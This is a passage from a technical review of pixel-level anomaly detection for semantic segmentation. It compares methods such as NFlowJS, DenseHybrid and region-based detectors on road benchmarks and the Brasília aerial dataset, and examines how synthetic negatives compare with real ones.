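| AnomalyTrack | 28.0 / 72.1 | 56.4 / 61.9 | 56.9 / 34.7 |
| ObstacleTrack | 15.7 / 16.6 | 71.3 / 3.2 | 85.5 / 0.4 |
| LostAndFound-noKnown | 30.1 / 33.2 | 81.7 / 4.6 | 89.3 / 0.7 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 1.8 / 44.9 | 43.2 / 15.8 | 39.4 / 9.0 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 12.9 / 39.8 | 72.6 / 18.8 | 52.1 / 15.4 |

NFlowJS does best on the two sets that score only the road. It catches 95% of the anomalous pixels with false alarms on less than 1% of the road, even though ObstacleTrack has many unfamiliar surfaces and some images taken at dusk. On AnomalyTrack, which includes scenes such as a leopard on a dirt road, it has to flag more than a third of the ordinary content to catch the same share. NFlowJS has a higher AP than all earlier methods on these three sets, but an older resynthesis method has a lower FPR95 on AnomalyTrack,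 at 25.9%. Grcić and colleagues' claim that NFlowJS outperforms all earlier methods on the three sets is therefore true only of AP.

AP is 89.3% on LostAndFound-noKnown but 39.4% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, though both sets come from the same recordings. Part of the gap comes from the larger scored area in Fishyscapes. In a two-megapixel frame, a false-positive rate of 0.7% on the road is about 2,200 pixels, while 9.0% on nearly the whole image is about 153,000. The training data also differ: the network for LostAndFound-noKnown was trained on Cityscapes, Vistas and WildDash 2, and the one for Fishyscapes on Cityscapes alone.

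Grcić and colleagues also applied the method to DeepLabV3+, a popular network with a higher mIoU on Cityscapes (80.7% instead of 77.4%). With this network, AP rose by less than five points, to 43.7% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and 54.7% on Static, and FPR95 fell to 8.6% and 10.0%.

The contribution of the generated patches is easier to isolate on StreetHazards, because NFlowJS and the first two methods below have the same mIoU on known classes. Uniform-target training here uses real negatives.

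| Method | Negatives | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | mIoU (%) | Open-mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | 7.5 | 27.9 | 65.0 | 35.1 |
| Maximum logit | None | 11.6 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 41.2 |
| Uniform-target training | Real | 14.6 | 17.7 | 61.7 | 43.8 |
| NFlowJS | Flow | 22.2 | 16.2 | 65.0 | 44.9 |
| SynDenseHybrid | Flow | 19.7 | 17.4 | 61.3 | 37.3 |
| DenseHybrid | Real | 30.2 | 13.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 |

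NFlowJS has nearly twice the AP of the maximum logit, but its open-mIoU is less than four points higher. Missed anomalies and false alarms still lower its segmentation accuracy by 20 points.

On WD-Pascal, NFlowJS reached an AP of 30.2%, compared with 34.9% for an OOD head and 33.8% for uniform-target training, both of which used real negatives. These AP figures vary by four to seven points between versions of the test set, so it is unclear whether the methods differ in AP. NFlowJS had the lowest FPR95 of the three, at 32.3%. The K yes/no classifiers of Bevandić and colleagues, which are not included in this comparison, had a higher AP than all three.

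### Error by distance

The table gives the full results of the test by distance that Grcić and colleagues ran on LostAndFound. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Distance (m) | NFlowJS | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | ODIN | SynBoost | OOD head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 16.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| 10–15 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| 15–20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
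| 20–25 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 13.4 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| 25–30 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 26.7 |
| 30–35 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 22.6 | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| 35–40 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 37.9 | 25.9 | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| 40–45 | 5.6 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 30.3 | 25.8 | 42.2 |
| 45–50 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 46.3 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 52.0 |

With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 46 metres from 70 km/h. NFlowJS has an FPR95 of 1.8% at the shorter distance and 8.8% at the longer one. The depth data end at 50 metres, so the test does not cover motorway speeds.

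The OOD head degrades fastest with distance, and beyond 40 metres it does worse than maximum softmax. This fits its known weakness on small obstacles. NFlowJS has the lowest error everywhere except at 5 to 10 metres, though its lead over the maximum logit shrinks from a factor of nearly seven to less than two. These figures are somewhat better than a vehicle would achieve in real use, since FPR95 implies a separate threshold for each distance. A vehicle with one threshold for the whole image would miss more of the distant pixels or raise more false alarms nearby.

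### DenseHybrid with and without real negatives

Grcić and Šegvić tested DenseHybrid trained on negative objects from ADE20k, and SynDenseHybrid, the same method trained on negative patches from a jointly trained flow. The table cells again show AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Test set | DenseHybrid | SynDenseHybrid | Change in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTrack | 78.0 / 9.8 | 51.5 / 33.2 | −26.5 |
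| ObstacleTrack | 87.1 / 0.2 | 64.0 / 0.6 | −23.1 |
| LostAndFound-noKnown | 78.7 / 2.1 | 78.8 / 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 43.9 / 6.2 | 51.8 / 11.5 | +7.9 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 72.3 / 5.5 | 54.7 / 15.5 | −17.6 |

The two largest losses did not appear in the validation results, where flow patches had an AP of 77.7% on AnomalyTrack and 86.2% on ObstacleTrack, slightly above ADE20k objects on both. With only 10 and 30 images, these validation sets were evidently poor predictors of the hidden test results.

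Comparison with NFlowJS helps to explain the losses, because for the first three sets both methods use the same network (LDN-121) and the same three collections of street images. NFlowJS comes within two points of DenseHybrid on ObstacleTrack without real negatives. Detecting small obstacles on a road therefore does not seem to require real negatives, and SynDenseHybrid's low AP there probably has more to do with its own training or score. The loss is greatest for large anomalies that can appear anywhere in the image, as on AnomalyTrack, where both methods with flow patches are more than 20 points behind DenseHybrid.

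A likely reason is that imitation street patches mainly teach a network to detect where a piece of road does not look like road, which is enough to find a box on asphalt. A large animal has a consistent texture and outline, and the scenery around it may also be unfamiliar, so the network has to distinguish an unknown object from an unknown landscape. Training with cut-out ADE20k objects teaches it what objects look like in general. ADE20k also contains animals, the most common anomalies in AnomalyTrack, so some of DenseHybrid's lead may come from overlap between training and test data. The loss on Static could also have either cause, because its anomalies are cut-out objects like those in the ADE20k training.

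There is no such loss on LostAndFound. Its streets resemble those in Cityscapes, and a detector can find most of its obstacles as breaks in a familiar road surface. On the Fishyscapes version, flow-generated patches raised AP, though FPR95 nearly doubled.

Grcić and Šegvić write that SynDenseHybrid leads the methods without real negatives on ObstacleTrack, LostAndFound-noKnown and Fishyscapes LostAndFound. Their comparison leaves out NFlowJS, whose AP is 21.5 points higher on ObstacleTrack and 10.5 points higher on LostAndFound-noKnown. SynDenseHybrid is ahead of NFlowJS only on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, by 51.8% to 43.7% when both use DeepLabV3+. On StreetHazards, its open-mIoU is lower than that of the maximum logit, which needs no extra training. In a test that treated some of the unlabelled content in Cityscapes as unknown, its AUROC was 92.9%, compared with 88.5% for the GAN-based method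 OpenGAN.

### Networks that predict whole regions

From 2022 on, many researchers replaced the pixel classifier with Mask2Former, a network that divides the work differently. It predicts a fixed number of masks, often 100, and a set of class probabilities for each mask. Shoeb and colleagues write $m_i$ for the value of mask $i$ at a pixel and $p_i(k)$ for the probability that the mask shows class $k$. The support for class $k$ at the pixel is

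$$q_k = \sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i.$$

These values do not have to sum to one over the classes, so a pixel can belong to no class at all. *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", turns this into an anomaly score:

$$s_{\text{RbA}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(q_k).$$

For example, a pixel in the middle of the road with a support of 0.9 for road and almost none for other classes scores −0.72. A pixel on the kerb with 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement scores −0.92, so the border looks less anomalous than the middle of the road. A pixel on an unknown object with 0.05 for each of two classes scores −0.10 and stands out.

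*Maskomaly* (2023) uses the same idea without further training. It marks pixels that lie outside every mask of a known class and lowers the score where two such masks overlap, which removes false alarms along borders. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation*, introduced EAM, which combines the anomaly scores of whole regions. They found that predicting regions helps even without fine-tuning on negatives, which they attribute to masks pooling evidence from many pixels.

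UNO adds a separate class for negatives. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, score each region by

$$s_{\text{UNO}} = p_{K+1} - \max_{k \le K} p_k$$

and then add up the region scores at each pixel, weighted by the masks. The first term is high for content that resembles the training negatives. The second raises the score of content that fits no known class well, which can catch objects unlike any negative. UNO also has a version trained on patches from a jointly trained flow, the same source of negatives as in NFlowJS. Its authors report state-of-the-art results with and without real negatives. The UNO scores in the benchmark comparisons below, however, belong to a model that Shoeb and colleagues list as trained on outlier data.

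Region-based methods improved the detection of whole objects more than they improved pixel scores. On ObstacleTrack, UNO's AP is 6 points higher than DenseHybrid's, but its mean component F1 is 27 points higher (77.7% compared with 50.7%). EAM's mean component F1 is 75.6%. Region-based methods outline complete objects, so they produce fewer fragments than methods that score each pixel separately.

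However, such a network can miss an object completely. On LostAndFound-noKnown, RbA and DenseHybrid have nearly the same AP, 79.3% and 78.7%, but RbA's FPR95 is 22.6% and DenseHybrid's is 2.1%. An extreme case is LR, a detector built on the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in response to prompts. LR has the best mean component F1 on that set, 72.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. An object that receives no prompt gets no mask, so its pixels may score no higher than ordinary road. Shoeb and colleagues also consider RbA, EAM and UNO impractical for real-time use in a vehicle because their feature extractor, Swin-L, has about 200 million parameters.

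### Features from general-purpose encoders

PixOOD and UEM take their features from DINOv2, which was trained on a very large set of unlabeled images. PixOOD uses no negatives. It models how the features of each known class vary, projects them onto a plane for each class and calibrates a boundary in that plane between known and unknown. On ObstacleTrack, its AP is 88.9%, slightly better than DenseHybrid's, and its FPR95 is 0.3%.

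UEM's external module, which is trained on real negatives, compares how well a feature fits the known classes with how well it fits the outliers. AP on ObstacleTrack was 94.4% when a classifier made this comparison and 88.3% when a density model did. DINOv2 features worked better than features from Swin, which was trained with labels, or CLIP, which was trained on captioned images.

"No negatives" means less for these detectors than for a network trained from scratch on street images, because DINOv2 was very probably trained on photographs of dogs, boxes and toys, even though nobody labelled them as unknown objects. That training could help the detectors separate such objects from asphalt, and it weakens any claim that the test objects were entirely new to the system.

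### Scores as of mid-2026

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares recent methods on the hidden labels of AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack. The table adds the two methods from the comparisons above that use flow or hybrid training. Cells give AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Method | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack |
|---|---|---|
| NFlowJS | 56.9 / 34.7 | 85.5 / 0.4 |
| DenseHybrid | 78.0 / 9.8 | 87.1 / 0.2 |
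| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| Maskomaly | 93.4 / 6.9 | – |
| RbA | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| UEM | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| OoDDINO | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |

LARAD has the highest AP on AnomalyTrack, and MultiShiftSeg has the highest on ObstacleTrack. LARAD adds a small trainable branch to a frozen segmentation network with a DINOv2 encoder, and some of its training images show objects from Cityscapes, such as bins, moved onto the road. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is designed as an addition to existing detectors. It first draws boxes around possible anomalies, then applies different thresholds inside and outside them.

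Published results sometimes differ. Mu and colleagues report an AP of 91.8% for RbA on ObstacleTrack, while Shoeb and colleagues report 95.1% and an FPR95 of 0.08%, which put RbA first in their 2025 survey. The two AP figures may come from different versions of the model.

NFlowJS is now far behind on AnomalyTrack and about ten points behind on ObstacleTrack. On LostAndFound-noKnown, however, its published AP of 89.3% is higher than any in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, which leaves NFlowJS out. The best AP in the survey is 85.4%, from the DINOv2 network trained with COCO negatives, and PixOOD reaches 85.1%. NFlowJS's FPR95 of 0.7% is also below the survey's lowest, the DINOv2 network's 1.2%. The survey's list for this dataset also lacks UNO, EAM and Mask2Anomaly, another region-based method, so the comparison does not establish that NFlowJS beats the strongest current detectors. The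 result does show that a fairly small network trained with generated negatives can do very well when the roads look like those in its training data.

Among recent training-free methods, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* extends Maskomaly. It fills in the outline of the road, finds gaps in the road mask, and uses CLIP to compare each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes, treating gaps that match none of them as anomalies. On the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, this raised AP from 17.2% to 67.4%, and to 75.0% with extra descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". It did not improve AP on AnomalyTrack's validation images, where Maskomaly already reached 94.1%. Masks alone thus handle large anomalies well but miss many small ones. The method still uses some outside information, since Maskomaly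 relies on four masks that its developers picked because they respond to anomalies.

A simpler approach did much worse. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) clustered the features of InternImage, a large pretrained network, and flagged clusters with low maximum logits. On RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images, this method had an AP of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%.

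Mu and colleagues list much higher figures for PixOOD, with an AP of 96.4% on RoadAnomaly and 93.6% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. These figures are hard to reconcile with its 68.9% on AnomalyTrack, whose content is similar to RoadAnomaly's.

### Gains from the network and gains from negatives

Shoeb and colleagues collected ObstacleTrack results that make it possible to roughly separate the two. The first row compares maximum softmax with Chan and colleagues' entropy training, which also includes a filter for false alarms.

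| Network and score | AP without negatives (%) | AP with real negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older pixel classifier, softmax-based | 15.7 | 85.1 |
| DINOv2 encoder, softmax entropy | 42.7 | 81.5 |
| Mask2Former, RbA score | 87.9 | 95.1 |
| DINOv2 encoder, PixOOD score | 88.9 | – |

Negatives add about 69 points to the weakest detector and 7 to RbA, so the gains from negatives and from a stronger detector overlap heavily. DINOv2 with plain entropy reaches 42.7%, so a better encoder is not enough by itself. PixOOD scores more than twice that with the same family of encoders and no negatives, because it makes better use of the features. NFlowJS reaches 85.5%, so generated patches can help an older network about as much as photographs do on this set.

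*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* also lists RbA's results on other images, with and without real negatives. With real negatives, AP rose from 61.0% to 70.8% on the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images and from 78.5% to 85.4% on RoadAnomaly. The largest gain, from 59.1% to 75.5%, was on Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are also pasted in, so training on pasted objects has an advantage anyway.

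Network size also affects the results. When Nayal and colleagues replaced a 128-million-parameter version of InternImage with a 256-million-parameter one, AP rose by 13 points on RoadAnomaly and 16 on ADE-OoD, although neither network was trained with negatives. If a new method uses both negatives and a larger network, much of its improvement may therefore come from the network.

On AnomalyTrack, the change of network affects AP more than the choice of negatives. Maskomaly, which uses no negatives, has an AP 15 points higher than DenseHybrid with ADE20k objects and 36 points higher than NFlowJS. Region-based networks already find the large anomalies on which flow patches fall short. They still gain most from extra help on small and distant obstacles, where NFlowJS did best with a pixel classifier. To test whether the advantages of region-based networks and flow patches combine, one region-based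 network could be trained three times, without negatives, with flow patches and with photographs, and all three versions scored on the same hidden images.

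## Results on aerial images

The photographs in ADE20k and COCO are taken from roughly the height of a car's camera, so a chair or a dog cut from one of them looks much as it would on a road, but unlike anything in an aerial image. From above, buildings appear as roofs rather than walls, there is no horizon, and a boat can point in any direction. Scale also differs, because every pixel of an aerial map covers the same area of ground. At 24 centimetres per pixel, a chair pasted in at a width of 64 pixels would be 15 metres across, and its fabric would show a weave that the aerial camera could not resolve.

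Satellite images can differ even more from ordinary photographs. *Out-of-distribution detection in satellite image classification* (Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues, 2021) uses images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 13 spectral bands. A colour photograph has three, so pasting one into such an image would require making up the other ten.

### Boats and harbours in Brasília

For *Panoptic Segmentation Meets Remote Sensing* (2021), de Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues had specialists outline 14 classes on an aerial map of Brasília that covers about 79 square kilometres. They cut 3,400 tiles from this map, each 512×512 pixels and about 123 metres wide. Grcić and colleagues used these tiles to test NFlowJS, with boats and harbours as the unknown objects. Their version of the dataset, BSB-OOD, has 2,840 training images with the 12 remaining classes, such as streets, lake,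 vehicles and swimming pools, and 184 test images.

The anomalies are small. Based on de Carvalho and colleagues' pixel counts for the whole map, an average boat covers about 345 pixels, or 20 square metres, and an average harbour about 1,780 pixels. If no two test tiles overlap, boats and harbours together fill at most 0.8% of the test pixels, so random scores would have an AP of at most 0.8%. The generated patches had sides of 16 to 64 pixels, which suits both boats and harbours.

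| Method | Negatives | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | 35.1 | 13.5 | 96.4 |
| Outlier exposure | Real | 32.2 | 9.6 | 97.0 |
| Energy | Probably real | 38.1 | 11.0 | 96.8 |
| GAN negatives | GAN | 31.7 | 9.2 | 96.9 |
| MOP | None | 24.5 | 10.9 | 96.0 |
| DPN⁻ | Probably real | 27.3 | 9.1 | 97.1 |
| JS loss and score | ADE20k | 38.4 | 12.5 | 96.5 |
| NFlowJS | Flow | 44.1 | 8.8 | 97.8 |

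NFlowJS is best on all three measures, but only its lead in AP is large. Three other methods come within a point of its FPR95. Grcić and colleagues write that training on real negatives beats maximum softmax. Outlier exposure, which trains this way, does beat it on FPR95 and AUROC, but its AP is three points lower. Training on GAN patches had almost the same effect as training on photographs.

An FPR95 of 8.8% still means about 23,000 falsely flagged pixels in one tile, or 1,300 square metres of ordinary ground and water. If anomalies fill 0.8% of the pixels, only about 8% of the pixels flagged at that threshold belong to a boat or a harbour. A mapping office might tolerate this more easily than a driver would, since a person can check the flagged areas later. De Carvalho and colleagues point out that new aerial images arrive days to months apart, so accuracy matters more than speed. Slow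 methods such as image resynthesis would therefore be practical here, but Grcić and colleagues did not include any in this comparison.

MOP and DPN⁻ are the two methods developed for overhead images. MOP, short for Morph-OpenPixel, deals with false alarms along the borders between classes. Da Silva, Nogueira and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open-Set Semantic Segmentation of Aerial Images*, marked a pixel as unknown if its highest softmax probability was below 0.7. If some of its neighbours belonged to known classes, the pixel then took the most common class around it. On BSB-OOD this kind of filter lowered FPR95 by 2.6 points compared with maximum softmax, but it also lowered AP by 10.6, perhaps because the boats are small. A boat of about average size, 27 pixels long and 13 wide, loses a fifth of its area if the filter strips one pixel all around its edge.

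DPN⁻ trains on known images and negatives. Its loss, like that of outlier exposure, favors equal class probabilities on the negatives, but it also pushes their logits down and those of known content up. One of its scores is the sum of the exponentiated logits, as in DenseHybrid's density. DPN⁻ nearly matched NFlowJS in FPR95, but its AP was 17 points lower, so more of its highest-scoring detections were false.

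### The same model with two kinds of negative

Most methods in the table differ in several ways. To isolate the effect of the negatives, Grcić and colleagues trained one model twice, with the same loss and score, and changed only what they pasted in. Objects from ADE20k gave an AP of 38.4% and an FPR95 of 12.5%, while patches generated by the flow gave 44.1% and 8.8%.

Grcić and colleagues suggest that real negatives perform poorly on these images because the camera perspective is different. This is plausible, but differences in scale, sharpness or texture could produce the same result. A network can use any of these cues to recognize a ground-level photograph, and can then satisfy the loss without becoming less certain about anything that might appear in a real aerial image.

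On roads, DenseHybrid often did better with ADE20k objects than with flow patches. The methods differ, but we would expect this reversal if photographs help only where they resemble the scene.

It isn't clear whether the photographs helped. The model trained on them had an AP 3.3 points higher than maximum softmax without negatives, but it also used a different score, JS. Testing the JS score on a network trained without negatives would separate the two effects.

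The choice of anomalies may also have favoured the flow. Some of its patches resemble lakes, and the harbours and many of the boats lie in or beside a lake. Training on patches that look almost like water is good preparation for detecting objects in real water, much as patches that resemble asphalt help with detecting objects on roads. The lake-like patches might be less useful for finding an unknown kind of building among houses.

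### One city and two related classes

The only anomalies on the map are 548 boats and 121 harbours, and the harbours account for more than half of the anomalous pixels. The pixel scores therefore depend heavily on how a method treats a few dozen piers. Harbours are hard to outline even for a network trained on them. In de Carvalho and colleagues' experiments, they had the lowest mask accuracy of the 11 object classes on the validation images.

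Grcić and colleagues report a spread for their WD-Pascal results and ablations, but not for BSB-OOD. A gap of 5.7 points is larger than the spreads in the ablations, but it could still change if the model were retrained or tested on other anomalies.

On other aerial images, scores varied widely with the class that was held out. In *Fully Convolutional Open Set Segmentation*, Oliveira, Silva and colleagues (2020) used Vaihingen and Potsdam, two sets of very detailed images of German towns, and held out each of five classes in turn. Their detectors score every pixel and are trained without negatives, because the team doubted that suitable ones would be available, or even useful, for segmentation. The best, OpenPCS, combines features from several layers, compresses them and fits a Gaussian density to each known class. On Vaihingen its average AUROC was 82%, against 68% for maximum softmax on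 the same network. The standard deviation over the held-out classes was 12 points on Vaihingen and 25 on Potsdam, where OpenPCS used a different network.

The difference between two methods may vary less than their scores do, but NFlowJS's advantage over ADE20k negatives was only 1.3 points of AUROC, for a single pair of classes. AUROC is also far higher on BSB-OOD than on Vaihingen, even for maximum softmax. Boats and harbours may be easier to tell from the known classes than, for example, grass is from trees.

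Da Silva and colleagues had already held out the same five classes on Vaihingen, again scoring individual pixels and training without negatives. With the missing class counted as "unknown", overall accuracy was 55.8% for a network that never rejects a pixel and only 57.5% with MOP. Their main problem was that the network tended to mark shadows as unknown.

BSB-OOD hardly tests how a detector handles shadows that point in different directions. *Panoptic SwiftNet* (2022), which trained a different network on the same tiles, reports that shadows pointed in roughly the same direction in every image inspected. Rotating the training images, which ought to help with aerial data, made the results on the validation images worse. A detector that does well on these tiles could therefore raise many more false alarms on images taken at another time of day.

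The way Grcić and colleagues divided the data may make the test easier still. Their training set has 160 fewer images than the original, so most of the 184 test images probably come from the original training part. De Carvalho and colleagues kept their training, validation and test areas apart, but their software allows tiles within the training part to overlap. The network may therefore have trained on some of the same streets and shoreline that surround the boats in the test images. This would reduce false alarms for every method, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the ranking.

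### Negatives photographed from above

ADE20k is a weak baseline for aerial images. Objects cut from other aerial datasets might work better than the patches generated by the flow, but Grcić and colleagues did not test any.

Research on whole satellite images suggests that real overhead negatives can prepare a network for a kind of land cover that they do not contain, if the training method makes good use of them. Gawlikowski and colleagues trained DPN⁻ to recognise urban areas and vegetation, used images of rock and pavement as negatives, and tested it on water. In regions absent from the training data, its AUROC was 86.9%, while an ordinary classifier trained to separate the known images from the negatives reached only 53.7%. DPN⁻ reached 95.5% in regions that it had seen, and its lower score in new regions is another reason to expect lower scores outside Brasília.

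Material for such negatives is becoming easier to find. *OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 157,674 overhead images in 189 categories, taken by satellites, drones and infrared sensors. Its benchmark scores whole images, not pixels. For the satellite images, it treats 94 categories as known and holds out 95 for testing, 47 of which differ only slightly from the known ones. It does not specify negatives for training, but 37 of the categories are objects, and a researcher could paste examples of these, excluding any boats and harbours, into the Brasília tiles.

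A leftover class from the same images, such as "clutter" in Vaihingen, is a less promising source. According to *iSAGE* (2026), the clutter differs so much between the training and test tiles that a network trained only on Vaihingen has an IoU of zero on that class. Another method did learn to recognise clutter, but it also used labelled images from Potsdam.

Some recent methods take their negatives from the environment where the classifier will be used. In *HOpenCls*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify the pixels of hyperspectral images, which can record hundreds of narrow colour bands. They object to separate collections of negatives because these may not resemble unknown content that appears later, and someone has to remove every known class by hand. HOpenCls instead trains on unlabelled pixels that mix known and unknown classes. For each known class, a separate yes/no classifier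 learns to tell labelled examples of the class from the mixture. Known pixels in the mixture act as wrong labels and would dominate the training, so the method first reduces the influence of all unlabelled pixels and then restores it for those that are probably unknown.

On WHU-Hi-HongHu, a difficult set of farmland images, using the mixture raised overall accuracy by 8.2% over the strongest alternative and the F1 score for unknown classes by 38.9%. However, the mixture can contain the same unknown classes as the test. That is an advantage when surveying one region, but it makes the score poor evidence that the method would detect something entirely new. Flow patches have the opposite weakness because they contain no unknown objects.

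Other recent approaches do not use negatives. In *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation*, Pereira, dos Santos and Najman (2026) also work on hyperspectral pixels. Their method, FOSSeL, learns features from unlabelled data, spreads the labels of a few known pixels to similar regions nearby, and then looks for pixels that belong to none of the classes. They also describe an older method, OCN, which treats some of the known classes as unknown in each round of training. These classes provide negatives with the right viewpoint and resolution from the existing training data. OCN would be easy to try on BSB-OOD, for example by treating swimming pools or football pitches as unknown.

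*OSDA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also drops the anomaly score. It outlines every region with a version of the Segment Anything Model and uses a multimodal language model to name the land cover. The outlines are accurate to the pixel, but without an anomaly score there is no AP or FPR95 to compare with those of NFlowJS.

No later work appears to have tested generated negatives for segmenting aerial or satellite images, so the evidence that flow patches work better than photographs on aerial images is still limited to the one comparison from Brasília. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that detecting unfamiliar content in remote sensing has received relatively little attention.

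## Other sources of synthetic negatives

The Brasília experiment compared flow patches with only one other kind of negative in the same detector. Grcić and Šegvić made a wider comparison on road scenes, training DenseHybrid on several kinds of negative and measuring AP, in percent, on four validation sets.

| Negatives | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack | Mean |
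|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 56.9 | 37.4 | 70.5 | 3.5 | 42.1 |
| GAN patches | 60.9 | 38.8 | 72.8 | 44.9 | 54.4 |
| Local adversarial attacks | 44.5 | 36.8 | 78.9 | 62.2 | 55.6 |
| Inlier crops | 64.3 | 36.2 | 77.2 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| Stable Diffusion images | 70.4 | 57.9 | 76.8 | 49.3 | 63.6 |
| ADE20k crops | 62.1 | 47.7 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| Flow patches | 60.2 | 46.0 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 67.5 |
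| ADE20k objects | 63.7 | 68.4 | 76.2 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

Inlier crops are pieces of ordinary street images pasted elsewhere. A local adversarial attack alters a region of the street image until the segmentation network misclassifies it, which leaves something like a blurred piece of street. The GAN patches come from a generator trained alongside the segmentation network, as in Lee and colleagues' method. Grcić and Šegvić also used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make 10,800 pictures from prompts that began with "A photograph of" and ended with the name of an ADE20k class.

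Among the sources that need no outside images, the flow has the highest mean. It leads inlier crops by 7.4 points, but about four fifths of that lead comes from ObstacleTrack. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, the crops lead the flow by four points, and the GAN patches are level with the flow. Without ObstacleTrack, the means are 61.3% for the flow, 59.2% for the crops and 54.9% for noise.

The lead of ADE20k objects over the flow also comes almost entirely from one set, Static, where the anomalies are cut-out objects too. On the other three sets, ADE20k objects average 75.3% and the flow averages 74.7%.

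These validation sets are a weak basis for ranking the sources, because they predicted SynDenseHybrid's hidden test results poorly. Grcić and Šegvić did not submit the versions trained on noise, crops or GAN patches to the hidden tests, so we don't know whether the flow would keep its lead there. On AnomalyTrack, all the sources except noise and the GAN are within three points of each other. The paper gives the flow's AP on Static as 46.0% in this comparison and 52.1% elsewhere, without explaining the difference.

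The near tie between the flow and ADE20k objects did not hold on RoadAnomaly, another set of real photographs, with 60 images. DenseHybrid reached an AP of 63.9% with ADE20k objects and 35.1% with flow patches, but its FPR95 was lower with the flow, at 37.2% against 43.2%.

The results for Stable Diffusion are the hardest to interpret. Training on its images gave the highest AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, but on ObstacleTrack the AP was 25 points lower than with ordinary ADE20k crops. Grcić and Šegvić used one segmentation network for the two Fishyscapes sets and another for the other two sets, so the reversal could be due to the change of network as much as to the different obstacles.

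A flow trained with the wrong signal can also do worse than noise. When Grcić and Šegvić replaced the uniformity loss in the flow's training with the losses of the OOD head and the density, AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound fell from 60.2% to 46.1%, about 11 points below uniform noise. They suspect that the networks overfit more easily when a patch only has to stand out from the street than when it has to produce equal probabilities for 19 classes. On StreetHazards, however, Delić and colleagues had found almost no difference in AP between these two signals.

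### How much comes from spotting a patch

Uniform noise resembles neither a street nor any object, so results from training on it suggest how much the content of a negative matters. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, the maximum logit of a model trained without negatives had an AP of 14.6%. DenseHybrid reached 56.9% when trained on noise, and using negatives from the flow instead added only three points. Most of the improvement on these real obstacles therefore did not require a generator that models the appearance of streets.

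Inlier crops, such as pieces of road or building, show known content, so by content alone the label "outlier" is wrong. They differ from ordinary parts of the image only in their edges and in how badly they fit their surroundings. A network trained on them can learn to flag abrupt breaks in a scene, which helps it find a box on smooth asphalt but would cause false alarms on the cracked, wet and patched roads in ObstacleTrack. This may be why the crops perform so much worse than the flow there.

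The results on Static count against the simplest version of this explanation, that the network just learns to recognise the edges left by pasting. All the anomalies in Static are pasted in, so a detector of pasted edges should do well there. Yet noise, crops, adversarial attacks and GAN patches gave between 36.2% and 38.8%, no real improvement on the 38.6% that the maximum logit reached without negatives. Blum and colleagues processed the objects in Static to make them blend in, so the crude edge of a rectangular patch may not be a useful clue. Objects cut from ADE20k, whose outlines are much more like those in Static, did help.

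A better control would be to also paste in known objects, such as cars from other street images, and keep their class labels. Patch edges would then surround both known and unknown content, so the network could not use them to tell the two apart. If AP on real obstacles stayed the same, the network must be responding to something other than the edges. Grcić and Šegvić did not include this control.

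DenseHybrid tested whether real and generated negatives complement each other. Each pasted negative came from ADE20k with probability $b$ and from the flow with probability $1-b$. Real negatives alone ($b=1$) gave the best results. OpenGAN had reported better results from combining real negatives with GAN samples. In the DenseHybrid test, however, each flow patch replaced a real negative, so the test shows that flow patches are poor substitutes for ADE20k content. It does not show whether they would help if each training image contained one patch of each kind.

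### Everyday photographs

Objects from ADE20k worked less well as negatives than patches generated by the flow in one of two tests on COCO photographs. The known classes in both tests were the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. The table gives open-mIoU and FPR95, in percent, for networks trained on Pascal images and for networks trained on COCO images (the COCO20/80 test).

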